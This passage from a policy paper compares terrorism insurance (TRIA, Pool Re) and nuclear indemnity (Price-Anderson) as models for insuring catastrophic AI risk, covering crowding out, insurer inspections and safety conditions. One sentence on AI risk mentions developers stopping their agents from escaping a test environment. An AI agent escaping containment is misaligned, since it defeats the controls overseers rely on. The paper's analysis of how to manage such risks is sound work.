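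Michel-Kerjan and Raschky rightly call their findings "tentative evidence" of moral hazard, because terrorism cover differs from property cover in more than its federal support. Firms with prominent buildings in large cities have the most reason to buy terrorism cover, so an insurer's terrorism business might be concentrated even without federal support. A stronger test would follow the same insurers before and after TRIA, but they seldom sold terrorism cover separately before September 2001 and hardly sold it at all for the next year.

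If the interpretation is right, the problem differs from the one Jaffee and Russell describe. Insurers didn't necessarily bring less capital into the market, but they may have relied on the federal layer instead of spreading risk themselves, making a very large claim on the Treasury more likely. The equivalent in AI insurance would be covering thousands of businesses that all rely on one model, and a backstop on TRIA's terms would make that cheaper for insurers too.

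### The evidence that private cover depends on TRIA

Insurance trade associations paid for the industry's best-known answer to these criticisms, a 2004 study by Glenn Hubbard and Bruce Deal for the consultancy Analysis Group. It estimated that letting TRIA expire could reduce US output by $53 billion and employment by 326,000 jobs, even without an attack. The estimate depends on how much cover private insurers would sell without TRIA, which is the point in dispute. If private capital had returned within a few years, the losses would have been much smaller.

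The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a committee of senior federal officials, reached a similar view in 2014 without industry funding. It concluded that the private market could not supply as much terrorism reinsurance as TRIA did, and that cover would probably become scarcer without the programme. That was a fair description of the market at the time, but TRIA's critics would also expect private reinsurance to fall short, because reinsurers have no reason to keep capital available for a layer that the government has filled free of charge for 12 years.

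Treasury's later reports have also been favourable. In 2026 the Federal Insurance Office judged that TRIA had generally achieved its aims and that cover remained available and affordable. It found nothing in the programme that discouraged insurers from offering terrorism cover or commercial insurance in general. But Congress had asked only about insurers' willingness to sell cover to businesses, and a programme can encourage those sales while discouraging reinsurers from covering the upper layers of losses. The report also comes from the office that helps to administer the programme, and it relies partly on the views of interested parties, most of whom want TRIA renewed.

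The programme's lapse in January 2015 provides more direct evidence. Insurers had filed conditional exclusions with state regulators, which would let them drop terrorism cover if the programme ended. Webel notes in his 2025 testimony that these exclusions took effect when TRIA lapsed. He thinks it possible, if not likely, that many insurers would try to exclude terrorism again if the law no longer required them to offer it.

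Still, 12 days is much too short to show whether new insurers would have entered or old ones returned at a higher price, and everyone could see that Congress was likely to revive the programme soon. The exclusions suggest that insurers would not carry the whole risk on their existing terms, but they don't show what terms insurers would have accepted.

Some private capital covers terrorism without federal support. Businesses can buy standalone policies that pay only for terrorism, and Treasury found that 74 per cent of those policies in 2024 were eligible for TRIA. Insurers of the other 26 per cent accepted the risk without the backstop. These ineligible policies may cover different places or smaller risks, so they are weak evidence that private insurers could replace the backstop in the middle of New York.

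### Where free federal cover was not enough

TRIA did little to bring private capital into the most extreme terrorism risks. It does not specifically include or exclude attacks with nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and an insurer whose commercial policy covers such an attack can claim the usual federal share. Yet Webel reports that most commercial policies exclude these causes of damage. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office found that insurers generally remained unwilling to cover them because the risks were so uncertain and the potential losses catastrophic.

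Insurers must offer terrorism cover, but only on much the same terms as the rest of the policy, so a policy that excludes all chemical contamination can also exclude a chemical attack. Many businesses that believe they are insured against terrorism may therefore have no cover for some of the worst attacks.

Crowding out probably doesn't explain this gap. Free federal cover can explain why insurers buy little private reinsurance above their deductibles, but it should make them more willing to sell policies. More likely, the deductible and the 20 per cent share still leave insurers exposed to larger losses than they will accept on a risk they can't price. An insurer with $15 billion of premiums would have to bear the first $3 billion of losses itself.

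The same could happen with AI. A backstop that copied TRIA's duty to offer cover might lead insurers to cover ordinary software failures but still let them exclude AI-assisted biological attacks, if their policies already excluded biological damage from other causes. The backstop would then nominally apply to the losses that most need it but pay nothing for them, because there would be no private policy to trigger it.

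### A partial test from the shrinking federal share

Congress has reduced the federal share enough to allow a rough test of crowding out. If free federal cover was keeping private capital out, more of it should have entered as the federal share fell. For the insurer in the table, the part of the loss open to private reinsurance has grown from $163 million in 2002 to $360 million now.

As the federal share shrank, private reinsurance for losses within insurers' deductibles grew, and insurers now also buy some for their share of losses above the deductible. The amount they must bear has kept growing even since Congress stopped changing the terms, because the deductible rises with premiums. By Webel's figures, total deductibles rose from $43.8 billion in 2020 to about $63 billion in 2024, an increase of roughly 44 per cent. Yet about 60 to 80 per cent of businesses, depending on the measure,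 still have terrorism cover. The Federal Insurance Office's latest data show some decline in how many businesses buy it and in the limits they choose, but the office cannot tell whether terrorism or the wider insurance market is responsible.

So the market probably didn't need terms as generous as TRIA's original ones for long. Some of the capital that now covers insurers' deductibles might have arrived sooner if Congress had raised the deductibles faster. But several other things changed at the same time.

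Private insurers might have accepted more terrorism risk for either of two other reasons, even if the federal share had never displaced them. First, they had more capital. After allowing for inflation, the combined capital of US property and casualty insurers roughly doubled from $523 billion at the start of 2002 to $1.08 trillion at the end of 2024. Second, they were lucky. The Treasury has never certified an attack, and it estimates that insurers collected about $64 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025, slightly more than the September 2001 attacks cost them. Those premiums added to the capital behind all their policies, which hurricanes and wildfires can also deplete.

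Private reinsurance within the deductibles would also have grown if the programme had crowded in private capital. The Treasury pays most of the losses above an insurer's deductible, so a reinsurer that covers only the deductible knows the most it can lose. It may be in the market because of the federal layer and might leave if Congress abolished it. The growth in reinsurance is therefore consistent with a federal layer that displaced private capital from the losses it covered and attracted it to the losses below.

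The test gives the least evidence about the highest layers of loss, where the case for crowding out is strongest. Congress has raised the deductible and trimmed the federal share, but the Treasury still pays 80 per cent of an insurer's losses above the deductible until the industry's losses reach the cap. The world's reinsurers held about $650 billion of capital in 2025, by Webel's figures, so they could carry part of that layer. It is still unknown whether they would do so at a price insurers would pay, because insurers have no reason to ask for a quote.

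## Did the US terrorism programme displace underwriting skill and safety conditions?

TRIA probably displaced little underwriting skill, because American insurers had almost none for terrorism when the programme began. They have since become better at estimating how much a single attack could cost them, partly because the Treasury requires them to practise. But TRIA doesn't require anyone to make buildings safer, and it weakens the financial reasons for doing so.

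### How insurers learned to measure their exposure

According to Trout, US insurers reacted little to terrorist attacks before 2001, although these had caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars. After September 2001, a market appeared for terrorism models, which resemble the models insurers use for hurricanes. They simulate an attack at a particular address and estimate the damage to each insured property nearby.

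An insurer can use that estimate to limit how much it covers in one place. Suppose it has $2 billion of capital and doesn't want to lose more than a fifth of that, or $400 million, in one attack. It already insures three neighbouring office towers, and by the model's estimate a truck bomb outside one of them would cost it $270 million. Covering a fourth tower would raise that loss to $430 million, so the insurer turns the customer away or offers a smaller policy. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk*, written just after the programme lapsed at the end of 2014, insurers generally did try to keep their exposure to an attack below 20 per cent of their capital, and most had an exposure of 8 to 12 per cent.

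The insurer in this example doesn't need to know whether the towers have guards or how likely the bomb is, and likelihood is what terrorism models estimate least well. Terrorism modellers have few attacks to learn from, whereas hurricane modellers have many years of weather records. Webel also points out that attackers keep changing their motives, methods and targets.

Insurers can correct terrorism models only very slowly from experience. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that attacks covered by TRIA would cause average losses of about $2.1 billion in 2015. If that average came entirely from a 5 per cent annual chance of a $42 billion attack, there would still be a 60 per cent chance of ten years without one. An insurer could learn little from a quiet decade about whether the estimate was too high. According to evidence that Trout describes as anecdotal, underwriters have great doubts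 about the models but consider them better than nothing.

TRIA can also lead an insurer with a good model to limit its exposure less. If the insurer in the example has $1 billion of relevant premiums, it would bear only $246 million of the $430 million loss, so it could insure the fourth tower and several more. This may help explain Michel-Kerjan and Raschky's finding that insurers concentrate their terrorism cover.

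TRIA may not have contributed much to the models either. Regulators and credit-rating agencies expect insurers to have enough capital to pay large claims, so insurers have to know their exposure with or without a federal programme. The attacks also gave insurers an obvious reason to start measuring their exposure, and TRIA followed so soon afterwards that the two effects are hard to separate.

TRIA probably did help in one way, by letting insurers set their own prices. Trout finds that the market for terrorism models appeared where regulators do not set national rates, unlike in France. An insurer that must charge an official rate has less use for a model.

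### What terrorism cover costs

The price of terrorism cover rose steeply after the 2001 attacks. Trout reports that Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Prices have since fallen, from more than 7 per cent of the median buyer's property premium in 2003 to about 3 per cent a decade later, according to survey figures that Webel cites. The Congressional Budget Office attributes the fall partly to TRIA and partly to changing views of the risk and a growing supply of insurance in general.

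Insurers do charge some kinds of customer more than others. In 2017 the share of the property premium that went on terrorism cover ranged from 10 per cent for hospitality and gaming businesses to 2 per cent for energy, mining and construction firms, according to data from the broker Marsh that Webel quotes. Prices also vary by state. But differences between industries and states don't show that a casino would pay less if it hired more guards.

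At today's prices, a discount on terrorism cover for hiring guards could hardly matter to most businesses. In the Treasury's 2026 survey, the Federal Insurance Office found that about 31 per cent of insurers charged nothing extra for terrorism cover within a broader policy. Where insurers did charge, terrorism accounted for about 2.6 per cent of the premium in 2025. At that rate, an owner who pays $200,000 a year to insure a building pays about $5,200 of it for terrorism cover. Even if the insurer waived the whole charge in return for better security, the owner would not save enough to hire one guard.

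Discounts could matter more for the most exposed properties, whose owners often buy standalone policies at higher prices. These policies bring in 15 to 20 per cent of terrorism premiums. Insurers have less freedom to vary prices with risk in workers' compensation, which accounted for about 40 per cent of terrorism premiums in 2013, because state rules limit them. Those limits would exist without TRIA.

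The Congressional Budget Office expected that if TRIA ended for good, insurers would try to take more account of each customer's risk and offer more discounts for precautions. That suggests TRIA was holding discounts back. But the office thought uncertainty about terrorism would still prevent insurers from matching prices closely to risk. Congress revived the programme too soon for anyone to check the forecast.

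### Why owners have less reason to protect their buildings

The Congressional Budget Office's main criticism is that the recoupment surcharge falls on all commercial policyholders, so an owner who makes a building safer doesn't get the full benefit through a lower premium.

Suppose barriers would cut the expected terrorism losses at a building by $10,000 a year, of which the insurer would save $6,000 and the Treasury $4,000. The insurer can afford to lower the premium by at most $6,000. If the barriers cost $8,000 a year, a fully insured owner won't install them, even though they would prevent more damage than they cost. The other $4,000 in savings would have gone to taxpayers and to policyholders elsewhere who might have paid the surcharge.

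By the same reasoning, insurers should care more about precautions as their own share of the loss rises. When Congress was considering raising that share from 15 to 20 per cent above the deductible, the Congressional Budget Office expected the change to give insurers "somewhat greater incentive" to price each customer's risk, and so to reduce losses from future attacks slightly.

TRIA's practical effect on precautions is unknown. The Congressional Budget Office found little evidence on the question and thought that ending the programme would reduce losses by an amount that "might be quite small", because businesses can't easily tell what a precaution against terrorism is worth. It also suggested that if the programme ended, some owners who dropped their insurance might protect their buildings less, since they would no longer go through underwriting, which informs owners about their risks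 as well as setting a price.

Ten years earlier the office had been more critical. Treasury & Risk's *CBO Calls TRIA Unncessary* (2005) summarises its view that TRIA discouraged businesses from making changes that would reduce losses. Industry sources called the analysis flawed. But the office also recognised that, if the threat proved temporary, free cover with no duty to take precautions might have kept owners and insurers from overreacting. Before TRIA passed, it had told Congress in *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risks* that too much federal insurance would make the private response too small, and too little would make it excessive.

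TRIA's rules may also directly hinder safety conditions. Insurers must offer terrorism cover that follows the terms of the rest of the policy, so those that don't require barriers or bag searches as a condition of fire cover would seem to have trouble requiring them for terrorism. They can still charge more, refuse to insure the building, or negotiate different terms once the customer has turned down the standard offer. Congress wrote the rule to stop insurers from offering cover that was worthless in practice, but a similar rule in an AI backstop could also make it harder for insurers to require safety measures.

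### What the Treasury collects

The public learned little about terrorism insurance from TRIA in its first 12 years. Webel recounts that analysts relied on surveys by brokers and other industry sources because insurers had no consistent duty to report. Congress created such a duty in 2015. The Treasury ran a voluntary survey (a "data call") in 2016 and has run a compulsory one every year since.

Insurers report the premiums they charge for terrorism cover, where the insured property is, how many customers buy the cover and how much private reinsurance they hold. Insurers with less than $10 million of relevant premiums are exempt. The Federal Insurance Office estimates that the insurers that responded in 2026 accounted for at least 99.7 per cent of premiums among the larger domestic companies and at least 74.1 per cent among the smaller ones.

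The Insurance Services Office, which also wrote the standard AI exclusion, gathered the answers in the latest rounds and passed them to the Treasury in aggregated or anonymised form. State regulators share much of the exercise. Congress receives a public report every two years, so a company thinking of selling terrorism cover can look up average prices by state and industry, but not individual policies.

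This information covers prices and exposure, not losses, since the Treasury has never certified an attack. The law's categories also don't include what owners do to protect their buildings. The Treasury can ask about other matters, but the standard categories alone wouldn't show whether a building with barriers costs less to insure than its unprotected neighbour.

### What insurers learn from imagined attacks

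Each data call also includes an imagined attack. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), who want a similar exercise for AI, describe the latest scenario. Terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and blow it up over data centres in Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and the types of buildings affected. Insurers then estimate their losses and divide them into the part within their deductibles, the part they would pay above their deductibles, and the part the government would owe.

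The scenario results show which insurers would depend on federal payments. In the 2025 scenario, set in Newark, only captives and certain foreign insurers would receive them. In the Virginia scenario, the Federal Insurance Office found that every category of insurer would. The Treasury would recover all its money through surcharges in both cases. A scenario involving nuclear power plants produced losses of more than $240 billion, according to Carpenter and colleagues.

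Lloyd's of London has run exercises of this kind for decades, so insurers can devise them without a government, but the Treasury has involved many more insurers. Carpenter and colleagues compare the 57 underwriting firms in a 2023 Lloyd's exercise with estimates of more than 700 insurers in the Treasury's 2017 data call. The whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Moody's, a risk analytics firm, is developing a commercial tool to help insurers with the calculations.

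The compulsory scenario exercise at least makes insurers consider something new each year, which addresses a real weakness. Trout's review of past catastrophes found that insurers priced recognised dangers fairly well, even when they were unsure of the odds, but failed badly with dangers they had never considered, such as the scale of the 2001 attacks or the effect of pandemic lockdowns on business insurance.

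The Treasury has also begun to model the accumulation risk in cyber insurance. The Federal Insurance Office used data from 61 insurers to build an artificial portfolio of about two million cyber policies, then simulated a ransomware worm that attacks a common operating system. Simulated losses averaged $239 million a year, with a 1 per cent annual chance of at least $3.3 billion and a 0.1 per cent chance of at least $49 billion. These figures ignore policy exclusions, and too few such worms have occurred to test the probabilities. The estimates still give insurers useful information that they could not get from their own claims records.

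To complete all of this, an insurer needs to know what it covers and where, but it doesn't need to visit a building or test a customer's computers. The public scheme has therefore improved insurers' ability to estimate the damage from a given event, but has done little for their ability to tell careful customers from careless ones. The improvement came from an order by Congress rather than from the federal cover itself, so a backstop without a similar order might not produce it.

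### How far the comparison with AI goes

An insurer can inspect a potential target but not the terrorist, and making one target safer may only send the attacker to another. In *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002) model how each owner's precautions can change everyone else's risk.

For example, suppose two towers each face a 1 per cent annual chance of a $100 million attack. One owner installs barriers, which cut the chance at that tower to 0.2 per cent but raise it to 1.6 per cent at the other. The first owner's expected loss falls by $800,000 a year and the neighbour's rises by $600,000, so their combined expected loss falls by only $200,000. If the barriers cost $500,000 a year, the first owner still gains by installing them, even though they cost more than they save the two owners together.

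Lakdawalla and Zanjani argue that governments subsidise terrorism insurance partly to discourage owners' precautions, including moving out of a prominent city centre, which may look like giving in. On this view, TRIA's failure to reward safer buildings is less of a fault than it seems. But their model also allows for the opposite case, in which one owner's precautions protect the neighbours. Which case applies depends on how the terrorists behave.

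AI accidents differ from terrorism because the developer creates the risk and is also the insurer's customer. A developer that stops its agents from escaping a test environment doesn't make a rival's agents more likely to escape. Deliberate misuse is closer to terrorism, since someone who can't get help with a weapon from one company's model may try another's. Even then, the insurer can test the model it covers, whereas a terrorism insurer can't test an attacker.

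TRIA's record may understate the harm a backstop would do in AI, because terrorism insurers did hardly any monitoring to begin with, and closer inspection of targets might have prevented few attacks. An AI insurer that made a developer fix a dangerous fault could protect every business that uses the model, so a backstop that removed the insurer's reason to look for faults would do more damage.

The US terrorism programme, TRIA, may be a poor guide to AI. Insurers hardly monitor frontier developers today, so the main question is whether they would start, and TRIA offers no example of insurers deciding whether to inspect the source of a danger. Its record does suggest that insurers can learn to measure accumulation risk (the risk of many losses from one event) under a backstop, which would be useful for AI. But the lack of safety conditions in terrorism insurance is weak evidence of how insurers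 would treat developers, because it could reflect free federal cover, the difficulty of judging precautions, or both. Nuclear power is a better comparison, since the operator creates the danger and an insurer can inspect the plant.

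## Did nuclear insurers keep inspecting plants under federal indemnity?

American nuclear insurers inspected plants while the federal government covered losses above theirs, and they kept inspecting after the federal cover ended. That cover never reduced what the insurers stood to pay, which is probably why it did so little harm to their inspections. But unlike AI developers, reactor owners also had to carry insurance, could get it from only one pool, and needed a licence from a regulator that could close their plants.

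### What the government pays

The Price-Anderson Act became law in September 1957. Insurers would not cover the largest nuclear accidents, and power companies would not build reactors that might bankrupt them. Congress therefore capped the total liability for one accident at $560 million. Private insurers covered the first $60 million, and the government promised to pay the next $500 million, which was the federal indemnity.

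Federal indemnity for large commercial reactors essentially ended in 1982, though writers on AI insurance often cite nuclear power as a model for a public layer of coverage. For example, Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, points to nuclear indemnity as one way to handle AI risks that private insurers can't cover.

A draft Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report to Congress, with edits by the commission's chairman (Hanson, 2021, *SECY-21-0072*), explains how Congress phased out federal indemnity for large reactors. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) completed the final version, *The Price-Anderson Act*, that December. In 1965 Congress decided that every extra dollar of private cover would reduce the federal indemnity by a dollar. In 1975 it required all owners of large reactors to contribute, at first up to $5 million per reactor, if an accident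 at any one of them cost more than the private insurance covered. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, owners' contributions could reach $400 million. Together with $160 million of private insurance, they provided the full $560 million of cover.

| Source of money for one accident at a large reactor | 1957 | End of 1982 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million | $160 million | $500 million |
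| Contributions from all reactor owners | None | $400 million | About $15.8 billion |
| Federal indemnity | $500 million | None | None |
| Cap on liability | $560 million | $560 million | About $16.3 billion |

The 2025 column is based on the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Each owner would owe up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a surcharge of up to 5 per cent if that were not enough. Ninety-five reactors take part. This layer consists of promises to pay after an accident. The statute, as OpenJurist reproduces it, limits each owner to $95.8 million per reactor after an accident and $15 million in any one year, before adjusting both figures for inflation, so full payment would take more than six years.

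If an accident causes damage above the cap, nobody is liable for the excess. The Act commits Congress to consider further relief and requires the President to propose a plan for compensating victims. Congress set "full and prompt compensation" as the goal in 1988, but Hanson's draft describes the commitment as "not an indemnity nor a government guarantee". The government still promises up to $500 million for accidents at some smaller reactors, including those at universities, and it also indemnifies the Department of Energy's contractors.

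Taxpayers may still have to pay after an accident at a large reactor. Plant owners' analyses, which the NRC compiled for the report, put the off-site cost of the most extreme accidents at $6 billion to $57 billion. The 2011 Fukushima accident caused more than $200 billion of damage. An owner therefore has little financial reason to prevent off-site damage above the liability cap, whether Congress later pays for it or the victims do.

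### What the insurers inspect

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is a pool of insurance companies that each take a fixed share of every nuclear liability policy. Its predecessors formed the pool in 1956. It offered $60 million of cover, when no other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million. By 2019 it had 23 members.

The dates don't quite fit CSIS's account, in which insurers waited for the state to cover the largest losses. The insurers formed their pool the year before the Act passed. They sold their first policy in June 1957, to a company that transported nuclear material. But they knew Congress was working on the problem, and they didn't insure a reactor operator until September 1958, so the prospect of federal help may have mattered.

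ANI's engineers were inspecting plants while federal indemnity still existed, according to the abstract of *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure* (1980). They visited periodically to protect the pool's assets and were particularly concerned about claims from workers' routine exposure to radiation, which would have fallen well within the private layer. Insurers look first for the losses they will have to pay, which here were workers' claims rather than the catastrophes that had led Congress to act.

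This is useful evidence, but it comes from near the end of federal indemnity. By 1980, private insurance had reached $160 million, and owners' contributions covered most of the rest. With 70 large reactors licensed, for instance, the federal layer would have been $50 million. The abstract doesn't show how thoroughly insurers inspected plants in the 1960s, when the government still bore most of the insured risk.

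American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) still inspects plants. According to its *Engineering for Safety*, ANI's engineers recommend ways to reduce the chance and consequences of a loss, and gather information for pricing. ANI also assesses new kinds of reactor. In WTW's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), ANI representative Seth Breitmaier discusses what engineers look for early in a project and where developers most often underestimate risk.

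The inspections affect what an owner pays, because ANI gives each site an engineering rating factor that can add a surcharge to the basic premium. According to Trout, John Gudgel found in his dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), that this factor correlates with NRC reports and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry self-regulatory body. Trout doesn't say how many plants were studied or how strong the correlation was, so it could be weak.

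A close correlation could arise because ANI's engineers independently reach the same conclusions as other inspectors, or because they learn some of those conclusions from them, since ANI keeps in touch with both bodies to avoid duplicating work. In the second case, the premium would reflect safety even if the insurer had discovered little itself. Neither case shows that the surcharge makes a plant safer, and it may be too small to do so. The average site paid about $1.5 million for liability cover in 2025, so a 20% surcharge would cost it $300,000 a year.

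A $50 million AI policy might bring in about as much in premiums, which seems too little to pay for much testing of a frontier model. ANI can inspect plants on such premiums partly because claims are rare. It paid about $522 million in losses and expenses between 1957 and 2018. It can also send the same engineers to every site and rely on other inspectors for much of the work. An AI insurer with only one or two developers as customers and no regulator's findings to use would find inspection harder to afford.

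### How well the insurers judged the risk

Insurers had almost no accidents on which to base their premiums. A 1981 study calculated the accident rate that would justify those premiums, which Trout reports as roughly one serious accident per 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The leading official estimate, from the 1975 Rasmussen Report, was one in 20,000. According to Trout, a 1992 NRC study of actual events found that the insurers' figure was closer to the truth.

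Trout takes this as a sign of insurers' accuracy, but premiums also cover expenses, profit and usually a margin for uncertainty, on top of expected losses. McClure (1972), in *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance*, describes insurers who opposed lower rates despite a good record because one accident could cost more than twice all the premiums they had earned in 13 years. Insurers may therefore have set premiums high enough to cover frequent accidents without expecting accidents to be frequent.

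The insurers' figure also fits the later record badly. The United States had roughly 80 to 110 large reactors between the end of 1982 and 2020, or at least 3,000 reactor-years. At one serious accident in 400 reactor-years, it should have had seven or more. It has had none since 1979 on the scale of that year's partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. At the official rate, fewer than one would be expected. Plants may have become safer after 1979, in which case both figures could have been right for their time. The insurers were certainly more cautious than the government's experts when caution was warranted, which is valuable in judging a new technology, but that isn't evidence that they could tell a dangerous plant from a safe one.

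### The owners' own insurer

The strongest financial reason to prevent an accident may have been the cost of damage to the plant itself, which Price-Anderson, the federal indemnity law, has never covered. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in liability claims and legal costs, while cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million.

After the accident, the NRC began requiring on-site insurance, now at least $1.06 billion per site. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the power companies, currently provides it. According to *The NTPL Insurance Market Today*, mutuals have largely replaced the commercial pool in this part of the market. Private insurers therefore lost that business to their own customers, not to the government.

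NEIL's members have good reason to care how their fellow members run their plants. InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiaries* notes that NEIL can charge each member an extra ten times its annual premium after heavy losses, although it has never done so. NEIL also employs nuclear engineers to help prevent losses. It shares risks with American Nuclear Insurers, which passed 27 per cent of its liability exposure to NEIL in 2019 and reinsures NEIL's cover for essentially the same sites.

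NEIL also requires its members to join INPO, which the power companies set up after Three Mile Island. INPO inspects plants and spreads good practice among them. Trout, drawing on Joseph Rees's history of INPO, describes a case in which a company ignored its warnings. INPO took the unusual step of sharing the warnings with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. No insurer has shown comparable power over an AI developer.

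INPO began while some federal indemnity remained, which is evidence that a public scheme does not prevent private monitoring altogether. But it began only after a partial meltdown, 22 years after the Act. ANI's inspections and federal licensing had not prevented the accident, and the companies evidently thought them inadequate afterwards.

### What kept the insurers inspecting?

One view is that insurers would have done more without the government. *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, an article Reason magazine published in INPO's first months, called for abolishing the NRC and repealing Price-Anderson. Safety standards would then be set by an organisation that answered to insurers, with INPO as a prototype. Nobody has tried this arrangement. Power companies and their suppliers have repeatedly told Congress that they would probably leave the industry without a limit on liability, in which case insurers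 would have no new reactors to inspect.

The federal layer probably had little effect on inspection of the plants that companies did build. It began above the private policy limit, so, unlike TRIA, it left the insurers' own losses unchanged. Inspections also continued after the federal layer ended in 1982. But Three Mile Island, the founding of INPO and the new contributions from owners all came within a few years of one another, so comparing inspections before and after 1982 doesn't cleanly isolate the federal layer's effect.

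The contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites don't have to carry nuclear insurance, because the government indemnifies them from the first dollar. They have no private liability insurer with money at stake, so any monitoring has to come from elsewhere. The Department of Energy (2023) maintains that its indemnity supports safety and that no adequate alternative exists, but it was assessing its own programme. Private insurers might have refused to cover some of these sites even without the indemnity.

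Commercial owners accept inspections partly because the law requires them to have financial protection. They could meet this requirement in other ways, but they have always bought insurance, and only ANI sells it. An owner can't switch to an insurer that inspects less, as cyber insurers' customers can. ANI can also make a plant safer without the risk of then losing the customer to a rival. Trout emphasizes this advantage, which would exist with or without federal money.

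Shared liability gives reactor owners a reason to monitor one another. Since 1975, even a careful owner has risked a large bill for an accident at someone else's reactor, and would pay as much per reactor as the owner that caused it. Trout also credits peer pressure, the industry's fragile public reputation and the constant threat of new regulation.

Strict licensing is the main obstacle to judging what the insurers achieved. The NRC sets safety rules, inspects plants and can shut them down, so a plant that fixes a fault after ANI's visit might have had to fix it anyway. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power*, treats the arrangement as a partnership between government, insurers and power companies. That is a fair description, but it means nobody has observed the insurers working without government regulation.

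### Private cover that did not grow

By the figures in Hanson's draft, the limit on the cover nuclear insurers offered fell by about 18 per cent after inflation, from $546 million in 1957 to $450 million in 2019, both in 2019 dollars. Just before ANI raised the limit in 2003, it was worth only about half its original value. In cash terms, it rose from $60 million in 1957 to $450 million in 2017 and is now $500 million. If Price-Anderson had drawn private capital into nuclear risk, insurers should have offered more cover after inflation as they gained experience.

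Private insurers didn't sell more cover because they had seen too few accidents to be confident about the risk, and their pool, ANI, had no competitors and so little reason to offer more. Free federal cover can't explain the limit. The law makes owners of large reactors buy as much private insurance as they can get on reasonable terms, and until 1982 each extra dollar of it replaced a federal dollar, so insurers could have sold more. Nor was the limit due to a lack of money, since ANI's members had more than $300 billion in combined capital, although it also had to support all their other policies.

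ANI's members have also come to keep more of the risk on each policy themselves. In 2019 they retained 66 per cent of the liability exposure, or about $297 million of a $450 million policy. That gave them more reason to inspect, even though the policy limit hadn't grown in real terms.

Reactor owners, not insurers, took over the layer of coverage that the federal government had provided. They now promise about 97 per cent of the money available after an accident. This history gives little reason to expect private insurers to take over a public layer for AI as they gain experience.

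### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies to inspect, little record of large losses, and a danger that insurers can examine at its source. An insurer could test a model before release, much as ANI studies a reactor design before construction.

The legal conditions are mostly missing for AI. Developers don't have to buy insurance, can choose among insurers if they do, and need no federal licence comparable to a reactor operator's. Price-Anderson directs claims to the plant's operator, and ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so the insurers in the specialist pool know that they will pay. AI losses are spread across deployers' policies, which often neither mention nor exclude AI, and contracts limit what deployers can recover from the developer.

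Congress could change those rules, and proposals for an AI developers' mutual are based partly on the nuclear model. Sharing losses would still be harder with so few companies. Five developers would each have to promise about $3 billion to match the reactor owners' combined contributions, and a flaw common to all their models could leave each of them with its own victims to pay at the same time. Developers also compete more directly than power companies traditionally did, which makes them less willing to share what they learn about safety.

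Reactors also change far more slowly than AI agents. A plant inspected this year will be much the same next year, and lessons from one plant may apply to others for decades.

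## What happened to private insurers in other public schemes?

Britain charges insurers for public terrorism cover, and private capital has taken on more of the risk over time. There is less evidence that British insurers monitor their customers, since the best-documented checks come from the public scheme itself. In the American flood programme, private companies sell policies without bearing any losses, and 45 years after the programme began there was almost no private flood cover for homes. Studies of disaster aid offer the best test of an unspoken promise of rescue, but they disagree about whether aid reduces insurance coverage, and the best-known estimate of a reduction is small.

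### How Britain charges for its public layer

Pool Re began in 1993, after IRA bombings had made insurers unwilling to cover buildings in Britain's major cities. It is a mutual owned by more than 100 insurers, captives and Lloyd's syndicates, and it reinsures the terrorism cover they sell on commercial property. Its members must offer that cover to any commercial property customer who asks.

Pool Re's members pay for their cover in advance, unlike insurers under TRIA. Each member bears its own losses up to a yearly retention, and Pool Re pays the rest. In an example from Pool Re's *Scheme Guide* (2024), a member with a retention of £7.5 million suffers £14.6 million of losses in one attack. The member bears £7.5 million and Pool Re pays £7.1 million. If a second attack follows in the same year, Pool Re pays all of the member's losses from it.

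Pool Re uses its own fund and private reinsurance before it turns to the Treasury. Pool Re's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–2026* (2026) sets out who would have paid for a very large attack at the end of March 2026.

| Source of money, from the bottom layer up | Amount |
|---|---|
| Members' retentions | £0.45 billion |
| Pool Re's fund, first part | £0.45 billion |
| Catastrophe bond | £0.10 billion |
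| Private reinsurers | £2.75 billion |
| Pool Re's fund, remainder | £6.99 billion |
| Treasury, up to the premiums Pool Re has already paid it | £2.37 billion |
| Treasury loan | Unlimited |

Since 1993 Pool Re has paid £634 million for 13 certified attacks, and it has never needed the Treasury's money. Pool Re says it would have to repay anything it borrowed out of future premiums.

Pool Re also pays the Treasury half of its premiums and a quarter of its surplus each year for this promise of an unlimited loan. These payments came to £233.1 million in the year to March 2026. Private reinsurers received £52.2 million that year for covering losses that were much more likely. Nobody can check whether the Treasury's price is fair, but the British government doesn't undercut private reinsurers by providing its cover for free.

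### Private capital under Pool Re

Pool Re's rules exclude private reinsurers from part of the market. A member must pass all its eligible terrorism business to the scheme, and it can buy private reinsurance only for its own retention. So private capital can return only if members retain more of the risk or Pool Re buys reinsurance itself.

Pool Re's member insurers have kept more of the risk over time. In 2019 Pool Re raised their combined retentions to £250 million for one attack and £410 million for a year, according to its *Annual Report 2019* (2022). In April 2025 it introduced a new system with only a yearly retention. By Pool Re's account, members' retentions then rose from £275 million to £452 million, and to £536 million a year later.

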